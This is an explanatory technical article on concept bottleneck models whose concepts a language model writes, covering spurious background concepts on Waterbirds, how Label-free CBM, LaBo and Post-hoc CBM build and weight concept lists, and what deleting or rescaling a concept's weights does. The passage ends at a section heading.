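# Deleting spurious concepts from concept bottleneck models whose concepts a language model wrote

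## What is a concept bottleneck model, and why delete a concept from it?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first scores an input on a list of named concepts, such as "hooked beak", "webbed feet" and "beach", and then predicts the class using only those scores. This lets a person see which concepts a prediction depends on. A CBM that predicts "waterbird" because of a beach, rather than a feature a birdwatcher might use, such as a hooked beak, will fail on a gull in a car park, so someone who reads its weights may want to delete "beach". Deleting a concept removes its influence on the prediction by setting its weights or its score to zero, whereas down-weighting only makes the weights smaller.

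The original CBMs needed people to mark which concepts were present in each training image. In a language-generated CBM, a language model writes the list of concepts and an image-text model supplies the scores, so nobody has to label concepts. This makes the models less work to build, but it also means that background scenery can get onto the list without anyone choosing it. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) had the language model GPT-4o write concepts for two of their data sets, then removed background concepts by hand.

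### Spurious correlations and worst-group accuracy

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a class that holds in the training data even though the feature does not define the class. For example, cows mostly stand on grass and camels mostly on sand, so a network can tell many photographs of the two apart by the ground. A spurious concept is a concept linked to a class in this way.

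The standard test case is Waterbirds, a purpose-built set of edited photographs that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted each one onto a new background, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Gulls, pelicans, mallards and other seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The classifier has to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird.

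In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) list the counts in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would therefore get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%. Sagawa and colleagues split each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, where the same classifier would get only half the images right.

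Average accuracy can hide this failure completely. Take an invented test of 1,000 photographs with about the same mix as the training set:

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 730 | 730 | 100% |
| Waterbirds on water | 220 | 220 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Waterbirds on land | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 972 | 97.2% |

The average accuracy is high, but the classifier gets eight of the ten waterbirds on land wrong. The group is so small that these errors barely lower the average. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any combination of class and spurious attribute, or $\min_g \text{Acc}_g$, where $g$ runs over these groups. Here it is 20%. It is the number to check when someone claims to have stopped a classifier from relying on a spurious correlation.

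Real networks behave much like the invented one. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. It made no mistakes on the training images, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but it learned nothing from those 56 that carried over to new ones.

Roder and Schweighofer repeated the exercise in 2026 and got 93.6% on average and 74.9% on the worst group. The two averages aren't directly comparable because Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their share of the training set, while Roder and Schweighofer use plain accuracy on the test set. When Roder and Schweighofer left the 240 mismatched images out of training, worst-group accuracy dropped to 33.4%, so even a few such images help a good deal. A much larger model had the same problem. They asked Qwen3-VL, a general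 model that takes both images and text, to sort the same birds and ignore the background, and it scored 86.5% on average and 70.6% on the worst group.

### The two functions of a bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its name and its usual notation. The prediction is

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)),$$

where $g$ turns the image $x$ into $k$ concept scores and $f$ turns those $k$ scores into a class. Each of the $k$ units that output a score is a concept neuron. In their bird classifier $k$ was 112, with concepts for wing colour, beak shape and the like, and the classes were 200 species. They also graded arthritis in knee x-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space.

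For the birds, $f$ was a single linear layer, which is also the usual choice in CBMs whose concepts a language model wrote. This makes deletion simple. Each class has one weight per concept, and the evidence for the class is the weighted sum of the concept scores plus a constant. The weights therefore show how each concept affects each class. If "beach" has a large positive weight for "waterbird", a high beach score raises the evidence for "waterbird" in every image, whatever the bird looks like.

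Deleting a concept works fully only if the image affects the prediction through $g$ alone. Some designs add a second connection from the image features straight to the class. Koh and colleagues point out that a user can then no longer change one concept cleanly, because the side connection may also use that concept in unlabeled form.

The bottleneck need not reduce accuracy much. On the x-rays, the best CBMs had slightly lower error than an ordinary network. On the birds, the best CBM got 19.9% of test images wrong, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

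The bottleneck by itself can protect against spurious correlations. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, and the best CBMs misclassified 48.2%. Koh and colleagues explain that many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the concept appears against many backgrounds during training and does not become tied to any one of them.

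But all their concepts described birds, and they warn that an arbitrary list of concepts won't necessarily make a model more robust. Nothing in the design requires a concept to cause the class. A CBM will use swelling to predict arthritis if the two go together in the data, and it will use scenery to classify birds if scenery is on the list. When Enouen and Galhotra trained a CBM on Waterbirds with a list of bird features and a stock of general words, its top five concepts for landbirds included "forest" and "tree", and its top five for waterbirds included "harbor" and "lake". This shows that the final layer will use spurious concepts when they are available, but not how often such concepts turn up in ordinary use, because Enouen and Galhotra left these words on the list on purpose.

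### CLIP

Most language-generated CBMs get their concept scores from CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one vector space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of an image and its accompanying text, collected from the internet. One encoder turns an image into a vector, and another does the same for a text. Training compares every image with every text in a batch of $N$ pairs, using the cosine of the angle between their vectors as the measure of similarity. It adjusts both encoders so that the vectors in the $N$ true pairs point in similar directions and those in the $N^2 - N$ false pairs do not. After training, the similarity between an image and a new phrase, such as "a photo of a beach", can serve as the concept score for "beach", with no labelled beaches needed. CLIP can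 also classify directly, by picking the class name closest to the image, but this is unreliable on Waterbirds, where it scored 60.0% on average and 31.5% on the worst group in Roder and Schweighofer's tests.

### Correcting one image or editing the model

Koh and colleagues designed their models so that an expert could correct the concept scores while the model was in use. If a radiologist sees that the model has scored "bone spur" high where there is only a flaw in the image, she can replace the score with the right value, and $f$ computes the grade again. In a simulation, replacing two of the ten concept scores with their true values cut the typical error in the arthritis grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Each correction is a local intervention, which changes one score for one image and leaves the model as it was.

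*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) contrasts this with global edits, which change the weights of the final layer and so change the prediction for every later image. Deleting a concept and reducing its weight are both global edits. They require no training images and no images from the place where the model will be used, because the user only has to look at the concept names and weights.

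Only the global edit makes sense for a spurious concept. Suppose a model is given a photo of a gull in a bamboo forest, scores "forest" highly and predicts "landbird". The forest score is correct, so the expert has no concept score to fix. The error is in the weight that makes forests count as evidence for landbirds. She could correct this one prediction by entering a false score, but the model would misclassify the next gull in a forest for the same reason. Enouen and Galhotra criticize test-time corrections in general on the same grounds, arguing that they repair surface errors while the faulty reasoning recurs with each new image.

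### Other test sets

Waterbirds is artificial, and researchers who test deletion or its rivals often add one or more of three other collections:

- MetaShift, by Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, sorts ordinary photographs of 410 classes into 12,868 sets by what else is in the picture ("cat with sink", "cat with fence"), so that an experimenter can, for instance, train on tables that always come with a dog and test on tables without one.
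- CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces from *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014), in which the usual task is to tell blond hair from dark and the spurious attribute is gender, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
- ISIC, named after the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, which according to *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018* (2019) runs the world's largest public store of magnified skin images, asks whether a lesion is benign or malignant, with rulers, hairs, gel bubbles and dark corners as the spurious attributes.

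Experimenters commonly use an ISIC split that deliberately reverses the link between rulers and cancer from training to test. *SwordBench* (2026) reports rulers in 81% of the malignant training images and 31% of the benign ones, but in 8% of the malignant test images and 86% of the benign ones. A classifier that has learned to associate rulers with cancer therefore does worse on the test images than one that has learned nothing about rulers.

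### What deletion takes for granted

A user who deletes "beach" sees only the word and its weight. The user has to assume two things about the concept scores to conclude that the classifier has stopped using beaches.

The first condition is that the concept neuron encodes what its name says. If the neuron called "beach" responds to gulls, deleting it removes evidence about the bird and leaves the model's information about the scenery in place. This can easily happen when birds and backgrounds are correlated in the data. *SwordBench* tried to find the directions for "water" and "land" in a network's features by comparing randomly chosen Waterbirds images with and without each background, but the resulting directions followed the birds instead. It had to compare birds of one type on the two backgrounds to get directions for the scenery. Koh and colleagues attach the same condition to their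 own corrections. They would not expect changing a model's concept scores to lead to meaningful results where those scores do not match the true concepts. They suggest checking the match on held-out images, but add that a skewed set of images can make a badly aligned score look accurate.

The second assumption is that no other neuron carries the same information. Leakage, which is information in a concept score beyond what the concept's name says, can break this assumption. For example, a "hooked beak" score might also rise a little whenever there is water in the picture. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) puts leakage first among the known faults of CBMs trained on concept labels. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) requires both proper concept detection and no leakage before a CBM's explanations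 can be trusted. The assumption can also fail without leakage. A "lake" neuron that detects only lakes, and detects them perfectly, still gives the final layer information about water behind the bird after "beach" is deleted.

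## How do language-generated bottlenecks name, score and weigh their concepts?

Most language-generated CBMs take their ways of listing, scoring and weighing concepts from three designs of 2022 and 2023: Label-free CBM, LaBo and Post-hoc CBM. They share a common form, which Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write as two matrices applied one after the other:

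$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \, [W_F W_C \, \phi(x)]_k .$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the vector of features that the backbone, a pretrained network, computes from the image $x$. The matrix $W_C$ has one row per concept and turns the features into concept scores. The final layer $W_F$ has one row per class and turns the concept scores into evidence for each class. A phrase such as "beach" can mislead the classifier as a named concept only if it has a row in $W_C$ and a nonzero weight in $W_F$. The developer's choices determine how easily a phrase gets both.

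### Label-free CBM: three questions for GPT-3

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from any trained image network and the names of the classes. They put three requests about each class to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020:

- to list the most "important features" by which to recognise it
- to list what is usually "seen around" it
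- to name its superclasses, meaning broader categories such as "container" for a beer glass

Each request includes two worked examples, which are the same for every data set. Oikarinen and colleagues run each request twice because GPT-3's answers vary, and pool the answers for all classes into one list.

The request for things "seen around" a class brings in its surroundings by design. *CEIR* (2023), which later put the same request to GPT-4, prints its worked examples. For a tench, a freshwater fish, the example answer is a pond, fish, a net, a rod, a reel, a hook and bait. For a beer glass, it includes a bar, a coaster, a napkin, a lime and a person. A classifier with "a rod" on its list can learn to recognise a tench by the angler's equipment. A spurious concept may therefore be a correct answer to the prompt rather than a mistake by the language model.

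Asking for surroundings is reasonable, since they are sometimes what the model has to classify. Oikarinen and colleagues also built a CBM for Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes. In that model, concepts to do with snow and ice rightly count towards the class "Mountain Snowy". The same concepts would be spurious in a model that has to tell wolves from dogs. The wording of a concept is therefore not enough to determine whether it is spurious, and the three requests don't specify which features are essential to the class and which only accompany it.

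For CUB, the collection of 200 bird species from which Waterbirds takes its birds, Oikarinen and colleagues used only the "important features" request, which produced 211 concepts. The list for CIFAR-100, a general collection with half as many classes, has 824. Leaving out the question about surroundings should keep out much of the scenery, but irrelevant concepts can still get in. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) lists invalid entries from the published CUB lists. Those from the Label-free list include "a Mohs hardness of 10", which describes a diamond, and "loud, rasping voice", which a photograph can't show.

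### The five filters

The pooled answers are noisy, so Oikarinen and colleagues pass them through five filters. They give a full example that starts from 177 concepts for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.

| Filter | Deletes a concept when | Examples from the CIFAR-10 list | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
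| Similarity to a class | its similarity to a class name exceeds 0.85 | "a cat", "a plane", "vehicle" | 164 |
| Similarity to another concept | its similarity to a concept already on the list exceeds 0.9 | "a street", "the ocean", "a gasoline station" | 154 |
| Presence in the images | its average CLIP score on its five best-matching images falls below a cut-off | "a mechanic", "passengers", "long legs" | 147 |
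| Accuracy of the neuron | the trained neuron's similarity to CLIP's scores falls below 0.45 | "a bed", "a coffee mug", "a house" | 142 |

A concept's similarity to a class or another concept is the cosine between their text vectors, combining results from CLIP's text encoder and a separate sentence encoder. Only the presence cut-off changes with the data set. It is 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 0.26 for CUB, and 0.28 for Places365 and ImageNet. Oikarinen and colleagues found the cut-offs mostly by trial and error, looking for models whose weights made sense to a reader.

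The filters delete "a street" because "a road" is already on the list, "the ocean" because of "the sea", and "a gasoline station" because of "a gas station". The road, the sea and the gas station pass all five filters. The sea can be a spurious cue for ships, as a lake is for waterbirds, but no step in the procedure checks whether a concept can be absent without changing the class, as the sea is for a ship in dry dock.

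Spurious concepts tend to pass two of the filters. The presence filter removes phrases that CLIP can't find in the training images, but a background must be common in those images to be correlated with a class. The accuracy filter removes phrases whose scores the backbone's features can't reproduce, and scores for large, uniform regions like water and sky are probably among the easier ones to reproduce. These filters do remove irrelevant phrases. Without any filters, the CIFAR-10 model gave "a bed" a small positive weight for "automobile", although the dataset contains no beds. The accuracy filter removes that phrase.

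Oikarinen and colleagues use the filters to make the concept list shorter and more readable, and they expected this to lower accuracy slightly. They don't present the filters as a defence against spurious correlations. The CIFAR-10 model scored 86.26% with all the filters and 86.56% with none. On ImageNet, the unfiltered list of 9,087 concepts was too large to train on, but most of the filters could be switched off individually with almost no effect on accuracy. The test images come from the same source as the training images, so these scores don't show whether a list is free of spurious concepts.

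The concept list also depends partly on chance. When Oikarinen and colleagues regenerated the ImageNet concepts with the same prompts, they got 4,380 concepts instead of 4,523. Accuracy barely changed (71.89% against an average of 71.95%), but the concepts behind individual decisions and their weights could differ considerably. Two developers who follow the same procedure may therefore have different background phrases to delete.

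### Learning the concept scores

CLIP could score the images directly, but Label-free CBM uses it only as a teacher. This lets the developer keep a backbone that already does the job well, such as a network trained on the 200 bird species. CLIP first scores all $N$ training images on all $M$ concepts, which gives a table

$$P_{i,j} = E_I(x_i) \cdot E_T(t_j),$$

where $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, $x_i$ is an image and $t_j$ is a phrase. The concept neuron for $t_j$ is a weighted sum of the backbone's features. Its weights are the $j$-th row of $W_C$, and they start out random. Let $q_j$ be the list of that neuron's outputs on the $N$ training images. Training adjusts the row until $q_j$ resembles the column $P_{:,j}$ of CLIP's scores, by maximising the similarity

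$$\text{sim}(t_j, q_j) = \frac{\bar{q}_j^{\,3} \cdot \bar{P}_{:,j}^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar{q}_j^{\,3} \rVert_2 \, \lVert \bar{P}_{:,j}^{\,3} \rVert_2}.$$

The bars mean that each list has been shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the cube applies to each entry separately. The measure, which Oikarinen and colleagues call "cos cubed", is the cosine between the two lists of cubed numbers, so it runs from −1 to 1.

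Cubing the scores makes the strongest examples dominate. A score three standard deviations above the average becomes 27, while a score one standard deviation above it becomes 1. A "lake" neuron therefore has to match CLIP mainly on which images look most like lakes, and much less on how it ranks the many images with no lake in them.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the measure on the output neurons of an ordinary ImageNet network, whose meanings are known because each one stands for a class. Matching each neuron to the class name with the highest cos cubed similarity gave the right name 63% of the time, averaged over four sets of images, compared with 10% for plain cosine similarity. An existing measure called SoftWPMI reached 77%, but it isn't differentiable and so can't serve as a training objective.

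Training stops when the similarity on held-out images begins to fall, and the accuracy filter then removes any neuron whose similarity on those images is below 0.45. The held-out images normally have the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training images, so a "lake" neuron that responds partly to waterbirds can still pass this filter.

### A sparse final layer

With the concept neurons fixed, Oikarinen and colleagues rescale each concept score to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training set. A score of zero then means "as much of this concept as in the average image", and weights on different concepts become comparable. They fit the final layer by minimising

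$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{ce}\big(W_F f_c(x_i) + b_F,\; y_i\big) + \lambda \Big[ (1-\alpha)\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W_F \rVert_F + \alpha \lVert W_F \rVert_{1,1} \Big],$$

where $f_c(x_i)$ is the vector of concept scores, $b_F$ holds one constant per class, $y_i$ is the true class and $L_{ce}$ is cross-entropy, the usual measure of classification error. The bracket is an elastic-net penalty, a mixture of two ways of charging for large weights. The norm $\lVert W_F \rVert_{1,1}$ adds up the absolute values of all the weights, and it pushes many of them to exactly zero. The Frobenius norm $\lVert W_F \rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of squares, shrinks the weights without zeroing them. With $\alpha = 0.99$ nearly all of the penalty is of the zeroing sort.

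Oikarinen and colleagues choose $\lambda$ so that each class keeps 25 to 35 nonzero weights. Their ImageNet model has only 34,550 nonzero weights out of about 4.5 million, so someone checking one class has around 35 phrases to read instead of 4,505. The sparsity constraint lowers test accuracy from 74.09% to 71.95%. But in the dense model, which lacks this constraint, the ten largest contributions to one decision account for almost none of that decision, which would leave a user with little to act on.

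The sparsity penalty grows with the size of the weights, so it favours whichever concepts reduce the training error most for a given amount of weight, whether they describe essential features or the background. On Waterbirds, the background alone is enough to classify 95% of the training images correctly, so a good "forest" score greatly reduces the error for little weight. Sparsity makes a spurious concept easier to find once the model uses it, but doesn't make the model less likely to use it.

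### LaBo: choosing the phrases that separate the classes

Yang and colleagues introduced LaBo (Language Guided Bottlenecks) in 2023. They also get their phrases from GPT-3, but they ask for far more text. They request 500 sentences about each class and split them into short phrases. They don't ask separately about surroundings, but sentences about a bird naturally mention where it lives, and these mentions can end up in the finished model. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* found "hollow trees or stumps" and "adds color and life to our forests" in LaBo's filtered CUB list, along with a phrase about a painter known as Grandma Moses.

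So many sentences give far more phrases than a reader could use, and LaBo has to choose a small set for each class. Write $S_y$ for all the candidate phrases for class $y$ and $C_y$ for the ones it keeps. It looks for the set that maximises

$$F(C_y) = a \sum_{t \in C_y} D(t) \;+\; b \sum_{s \in S_y} \max_{t \in C_y} \text{sim}(s, t),$$

where $D$ measures discriminability, the second sum measures coverage, and $a$ and $b$ set the balance between them.

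To compute $D(t)$, LaBo averages the CLIP similarity between the phrase $t$ and the training images of each class. Dividing by the total over all classes gives each class's share, $p(y \mid t)$, and then

$$D(t) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid t) \log p(y \mid t).$$

This is the negative of the entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a quantity is spread. $D$ is lowest when a phrase fits every class equally well, and it rises towards zero as the phrase's similarity concentrates on one class. Some invented numbers for a model with two classes show how it treats a background:

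| Phrase | Average similarity to waterbirds | Average similarity to landbirds | Shares | $D(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "two wings" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50%, 50% | −0.693 |
| "webbed feet" | 0.22 | 0.18 | 55%, 45% | −0.688 |
| "sandy beach" | 0.24 | 0.16 | 60%, 40% | −0.673 |

"Sandy beach" scores higher than "webbed feet" because it separates the two sets of training images better, perhaps since the beach fills half the picture while the feet are under water. The calculation uses only the images and their class labels, so it can't distinguish a phrase that separates the birds from one that separates the backdrops. Label-free CBM merely fails to remove spurious concepts, but LaBo's score can favor them, and it favors them more as the spurious correlation gets stronger.

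The second sum, coverage, can also favour spurious phrases. It adds up how similar each candidate phrase is to its nearest neighbour among the chosen phrases, so a choice that leaves a whole group of candidates without a near neighbour scores badly. If a sizeable share of GPT-3's sentences about ducks concern ponds and reeds, the best way to cover them is to include a phrase about ponds or reeds.

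LaBo then uses CLIP's dot products as the concept scores, without any training at this step. The rows of $W_C$ are the text vectors of the chosen phrases. This makes the bottleneck quick to build, but it requires CLIP as the backbone, and LaBo has no counterpart to Label-free CBM's check on whether a trained neuron matches its concept.

The final layer is unusual too. LaBo passes the weights for each class through a softmax over the concepts, which turns any list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to one:

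$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_t w_{y,t} \; E_I(x) \cdot E_T(t), \qquad w_{y,t} = \frac{e^{W_{y,t}}}{\sum_{t'} e^{W_{y,t'}}}.$$

The evidence for a class is thus a weighted average of its concept scores, so no phrase can count directly against a class. "Beach" can favour "waterbird" over "landbird" only by having a larger share of the waterbird weights than of the landbird weights. A Label-free CBM, by contrast, uses negative weights, and its CIFAR-10 model treats the absence of a tail as evidence for "automobile". LaBo's softmax also never produces an exact zero, so every phrase on its list has some influence on every class, though most of these influences may be negligible.

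### Post-hoc CBM: words from a knowledge graph

The concept names in a Post-hoc CBM do not have to come from a language model. This section includes the method because most of the published tests of deletion use it, and because the version that scores concepts with CLIP works the same way as a language-generated CBM once the list of concepts is written. A developer could replace that list with one written by GPT-3 without changing the rest of the method.

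For that version, Yuksekgonul and colleagues take their words from ConceptNet, an open database of words joined by labelled relations. They look up each class name and collect everything connected to it by one of five relations: what the thing has (a cat has whiskers), what it is, what it is part of, what properties it has and what it is made of. This gave 206 concepts for CIFAR-10 and 527 for CIFAR-100.

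Language models replaced the ConceptNet database largely because they can generate concepts for almost any class, including those the database lacks. When Oikarinen and colleagues used ConceptNet's words instead of GPT-3's in their own procedure, accuracy stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of the GPT-3 version on four data sets. On CUB it fell from 74.31% to 2.19%, because ConceptNet has no useful entry for a species such as the groove-billed ani.

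Each concept $i$ has a vector $c_i$ in the backbone's feature space, and the concept score is the projection of the image's features onto it:

$$f_C^{(i)}(x) = \frac{\langle \phi(x), c_i \rangle}{\lVert c_i \rVert_2^2}.$$

In the CLIP version, $c_i$ is the text vector of the phrase. If that vector has length one, the denominator is 1 and the score is the same dot product that LaBo uses. For other backbones, Yuksekgonul and colleagues take 50 pairs of labelled images with and without the concept, train a linear classifier to separate them, and use the direction perpendicular to its boundary as $c_i$. These images can come from a different dataset, so nobody has to label the training images for concepts. As before, the final layer is linear with an elastic-net penalty at $\alpha = 0.99$.

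Concepts that describe an object's surroundings can get large weights, even though none of the five ConceptNet relations covers what is usually found near an object. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained the model on COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes, using 20 kinds of object that earlier researchers had picked because they often appear with the same other objects. The five concepts with the largest weights for "hair drier" were shower, bathroom, toiletry, plumbing fixture and toilet, none of which describes a hair drier. The top five for "car" included "traffic circle" and "intersection", and the top five for "cup" included "dining table".

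One likely reason is that all the words are pooled into a single list, and the final layer can give any word a weight for any class. A word that properly describes one object can then serve as background for another. The same holds for Label-free CBM and any other design that merges its lists. Asking carefully about each class separately therefore does not keep context out, because a concept such as "a pond" has to enter the list only once to be available to every class.

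In some of their experiments, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a ready-made bank of 170 visual concepts that wasn't tailored to any task. It includes objects such as dogs, settings such as snow, and image qualities such as blurriness. If every table in the training images has a dog beside it, the final layer can use "dog" to predict "table".

Yuksekgonul and colleagues count this as a strength, because the weights revealed the biases that earlier researchers had found in COCO-Stuff and suggested new ones, such as "chimney" for "clock". They also note that a context must be on the concept list for the weights to reveal it. Removing scenery from the list would make the bias harder to notice without necessarily removing it from the images or the backbone's features.

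### The variant with a residual path

Concept scores don't always hold enough information to match the original network. On CIFAR-100 the Post-hoc CBM with CLIP concepts got 60.0% of images right, and the original model got 70.1%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore offer a hybrid called PCBM-h, which adds a side connection around the concepts, called a residual path:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max \big[\, g(f_C(x)) + r(\phi(x)) \,\big], \qquad r(\phi(x)) = w_r^{\top} \phi(x) + b_r .$$

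Here $g$ is the final layer and $r$ is a second linear layer that reads all the backbone's features. $g$ is trained first and frozen, and then $r$ is trained to correct $g$'s errors. This raised CIFAR-100 accuracy to 69.1%.

Since $g$ stays frozen, a PCBM-h has the same concept weights as the plain model, but they no longer show every influence on the prediction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the residual path $r$ overrode the concept-based prediction mostly when that prediction had low confidence and was probably wrong. This is reassuring for images like those in training, where $r$ learned to correct such errors. But $r$ can also use the background of an image if that helps to correct them.

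### How developers make the lists now

Recent papers still use the original requests. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reuses all three, including their worked examples. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) gives GPT-4 the requests for "important features" and for things "seen around" a class, then filters the answers by length, similarity to the class names and CLIP activation. A better language model writes better answers, but it still lists surroundings when the request asks for them.

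In *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Li and Huai (2026) follow the Label-free prompting strategy, giving the "important features" request as their example, and then use an object detector to look for each phrase in the training images. They keep the detections above a confidence threshold, which they set by limiting three kinds of loss: for concepts that match the image poorly compared with those of other classes, for poor coverage of the candidate phrases, and for redundancy. The first two closely resemble LaBo's criteria. A spurious concept can pass this check, because a detector can correctly find a tree stump in a picture of a woodpecker even though the stump isn't part of the bird.

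A detector doesn't always remove plain nonsense either. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* reports that VLG-CBM, a 2024 design that also grounds its concepts with a detector, still had "a trackpad or mouse" on its CUB list. Detector-based labels can also be wrong because Li and Huai, like Shi and colleagues, ask the detector only about the phrases that the language model wrote for the image's own class. If "pond" is on the list for tench but not for goldfish, an image of a goldfish in a pond is labeled as having no pond. The "pond" labels are then more strongly correlated with the class than actual ponds are.

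Some bottlenecks don't use a separate concept list for each class. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the 20,000 most common English words, which include many words for scenery and introduce other confusions. For example, the class "drake", a male duck, picked up the concepts "Rihanna" and "lyric" because the text encoder associates the word more strongly with the musician. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, object to lists based on class names alone. They have a model write a caption for each image, train a text classifier on the captions, and extract the concepts from that classifier. The concepts then come from what is in the photographs, which can include the background, since a caption for a gull on a beach will usually mention the beach.

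## What does deleting or down-weighting a concept change in the model?

With a linear final layer, a concept affects a class through a single product. For class $y$, concept $i$ and image $x$, the concept's contribution is

$$w_{y,i}\, s_i(x),$$

the final-layer weight times the concept score. Deletion makes the product zero, and down-weighting shrinks it: halving the weight of "beach" halves its contribution to every image. Nothing before the final layer changes. The backbone still computes the same features, and the "beach" neuron still outputs a score.

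A user can delete or down-weight a concept in several ways:

| Operation | What the user changes | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Prune | Sets the concept's weight to zero for one class | One class, all images |
| Delete for all classes | Sets the concept's weight to zero for every class | All classes, all images |
| Prune and rescale | Prunes, then enlarges the class's other weights | One class, all images |
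| Shift | Adds an amount to one class's weight and subtracts it from another's | Two classes, all images |
| Zero the score | Sets the concept score to zero for one image | All classes, one image |
| Drop and refit | Removes the concept and trains the final layer again | Potentially every weight |

### One class or every class

Yuksekgonul and colleagues prune for one class at a time. Where tables always appear with a dog, they set the weight of "dog" to zero for the class "table" and leave its weights for other classes unchanged. The model can still use "dog" to recognise dogs.

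A prediction depends on how the classes' scores compare, so a concept can still affect it after the concept's weight for one class is pruned. Suppose "beach" has a weight of 0.6 for "waterbird" and −0.4 for "landbird". Each one-point increase in the beach score then raises the waterbird score by 1.0 relative to the landbird score. Pruning the waterbird weight reduces this effect to 0.4. Yuksekgonul and colleagues edit only positive weights, for simplicity, so their edit would leave the −0.4 in place.

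Pruning a concept's weight for only one class can create a dependence on the background. If "beach" has a weight of 0.6 for both waterbird and landbird, the two contributions cancel and the beach score doesn't affect the prediction. Pruning only the waterbird weight would make every beach count as evidence for a landbird. Setting the weight to zero for all classes avoids this.

Deleting or down-weighting a concept in a PCBM-h, the hybrid with a residual path, does not change the residual path. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that information about the deleted concept may remain there. The residual path also learned to correct the errors of the original concept weights, and it still makes the same corrections after the edit.

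### Rescaling the weights that remain

Pruning a large weight leaves a class with less total weight than its rivals. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compensate by enlarging the weights that remain. If $P$ is the set of pruned weights for a class and $R$ the set that remains, each remaining weight becomes

$$\tilde{w}_i = w_i \left(1 + \frac{\lVert w_P \rVert_1}{\lVert w_R \rVert_1}\right),$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. This restores the class's total absolute weight to what it was before.

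Suppose a "waterbird" class has weights of 0.6 for "beach", 0.3 for "hooked beak" and 0.1 for "webbed feet". Pruning "beach" leaves a total weight of 0.4. The rescaling factor is $1 + 0.6/0.4 = 2.5$, so "hooked beak" rises to 0.75 and "webbed feet" to 0.25.

The table below applies these weights to three photographs with invented concept scores. For simplicity, the beak and feet scores are equal in each photograph, and the evidence for "landbird" is always 15, so the model predicts "waterbird" when the waterbird evidence exceeds 15.

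| Photograph | Beach score | Beak and feet scores | Original evidence | Pruned | Pruned and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull on a beach | 20 | 16 | 18.4 | 6.4 | 16.0 |
| Gull in a car park | 12 | 16 | 13.6 | 6.4 | 16.0 |
| Sparrow on a beach | 20 | 13 | 17.2 | 5.2 | 13.0 |

The original model classifies only the gull on the beach correctly. After pruning, the model has the same evidence for both gulls, so the beach no longer matters, but it now calls all three birds landbirds. With rescaling, it classifies all three correctly.

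It works this well only because the invented beak and feet scores separate gulls from sparrows whatever the background. Rescaling also multiplies every error in the remaining scores by 2.5. If the "webbed feet" score rises by 2 points whenever the picture contains water, that error used to add 0.2 to the waterbird evidence and now adds 0.5.

The formula can also fail to preserve the sum of the weights when some of the remaining weights are negative. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 and the first is deleted, the factor is still 2.5 and the remaining weights become 0.75 and −0.25. Their absolute values still add up to 1.0, but the plain sum falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

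### What a score of zero means

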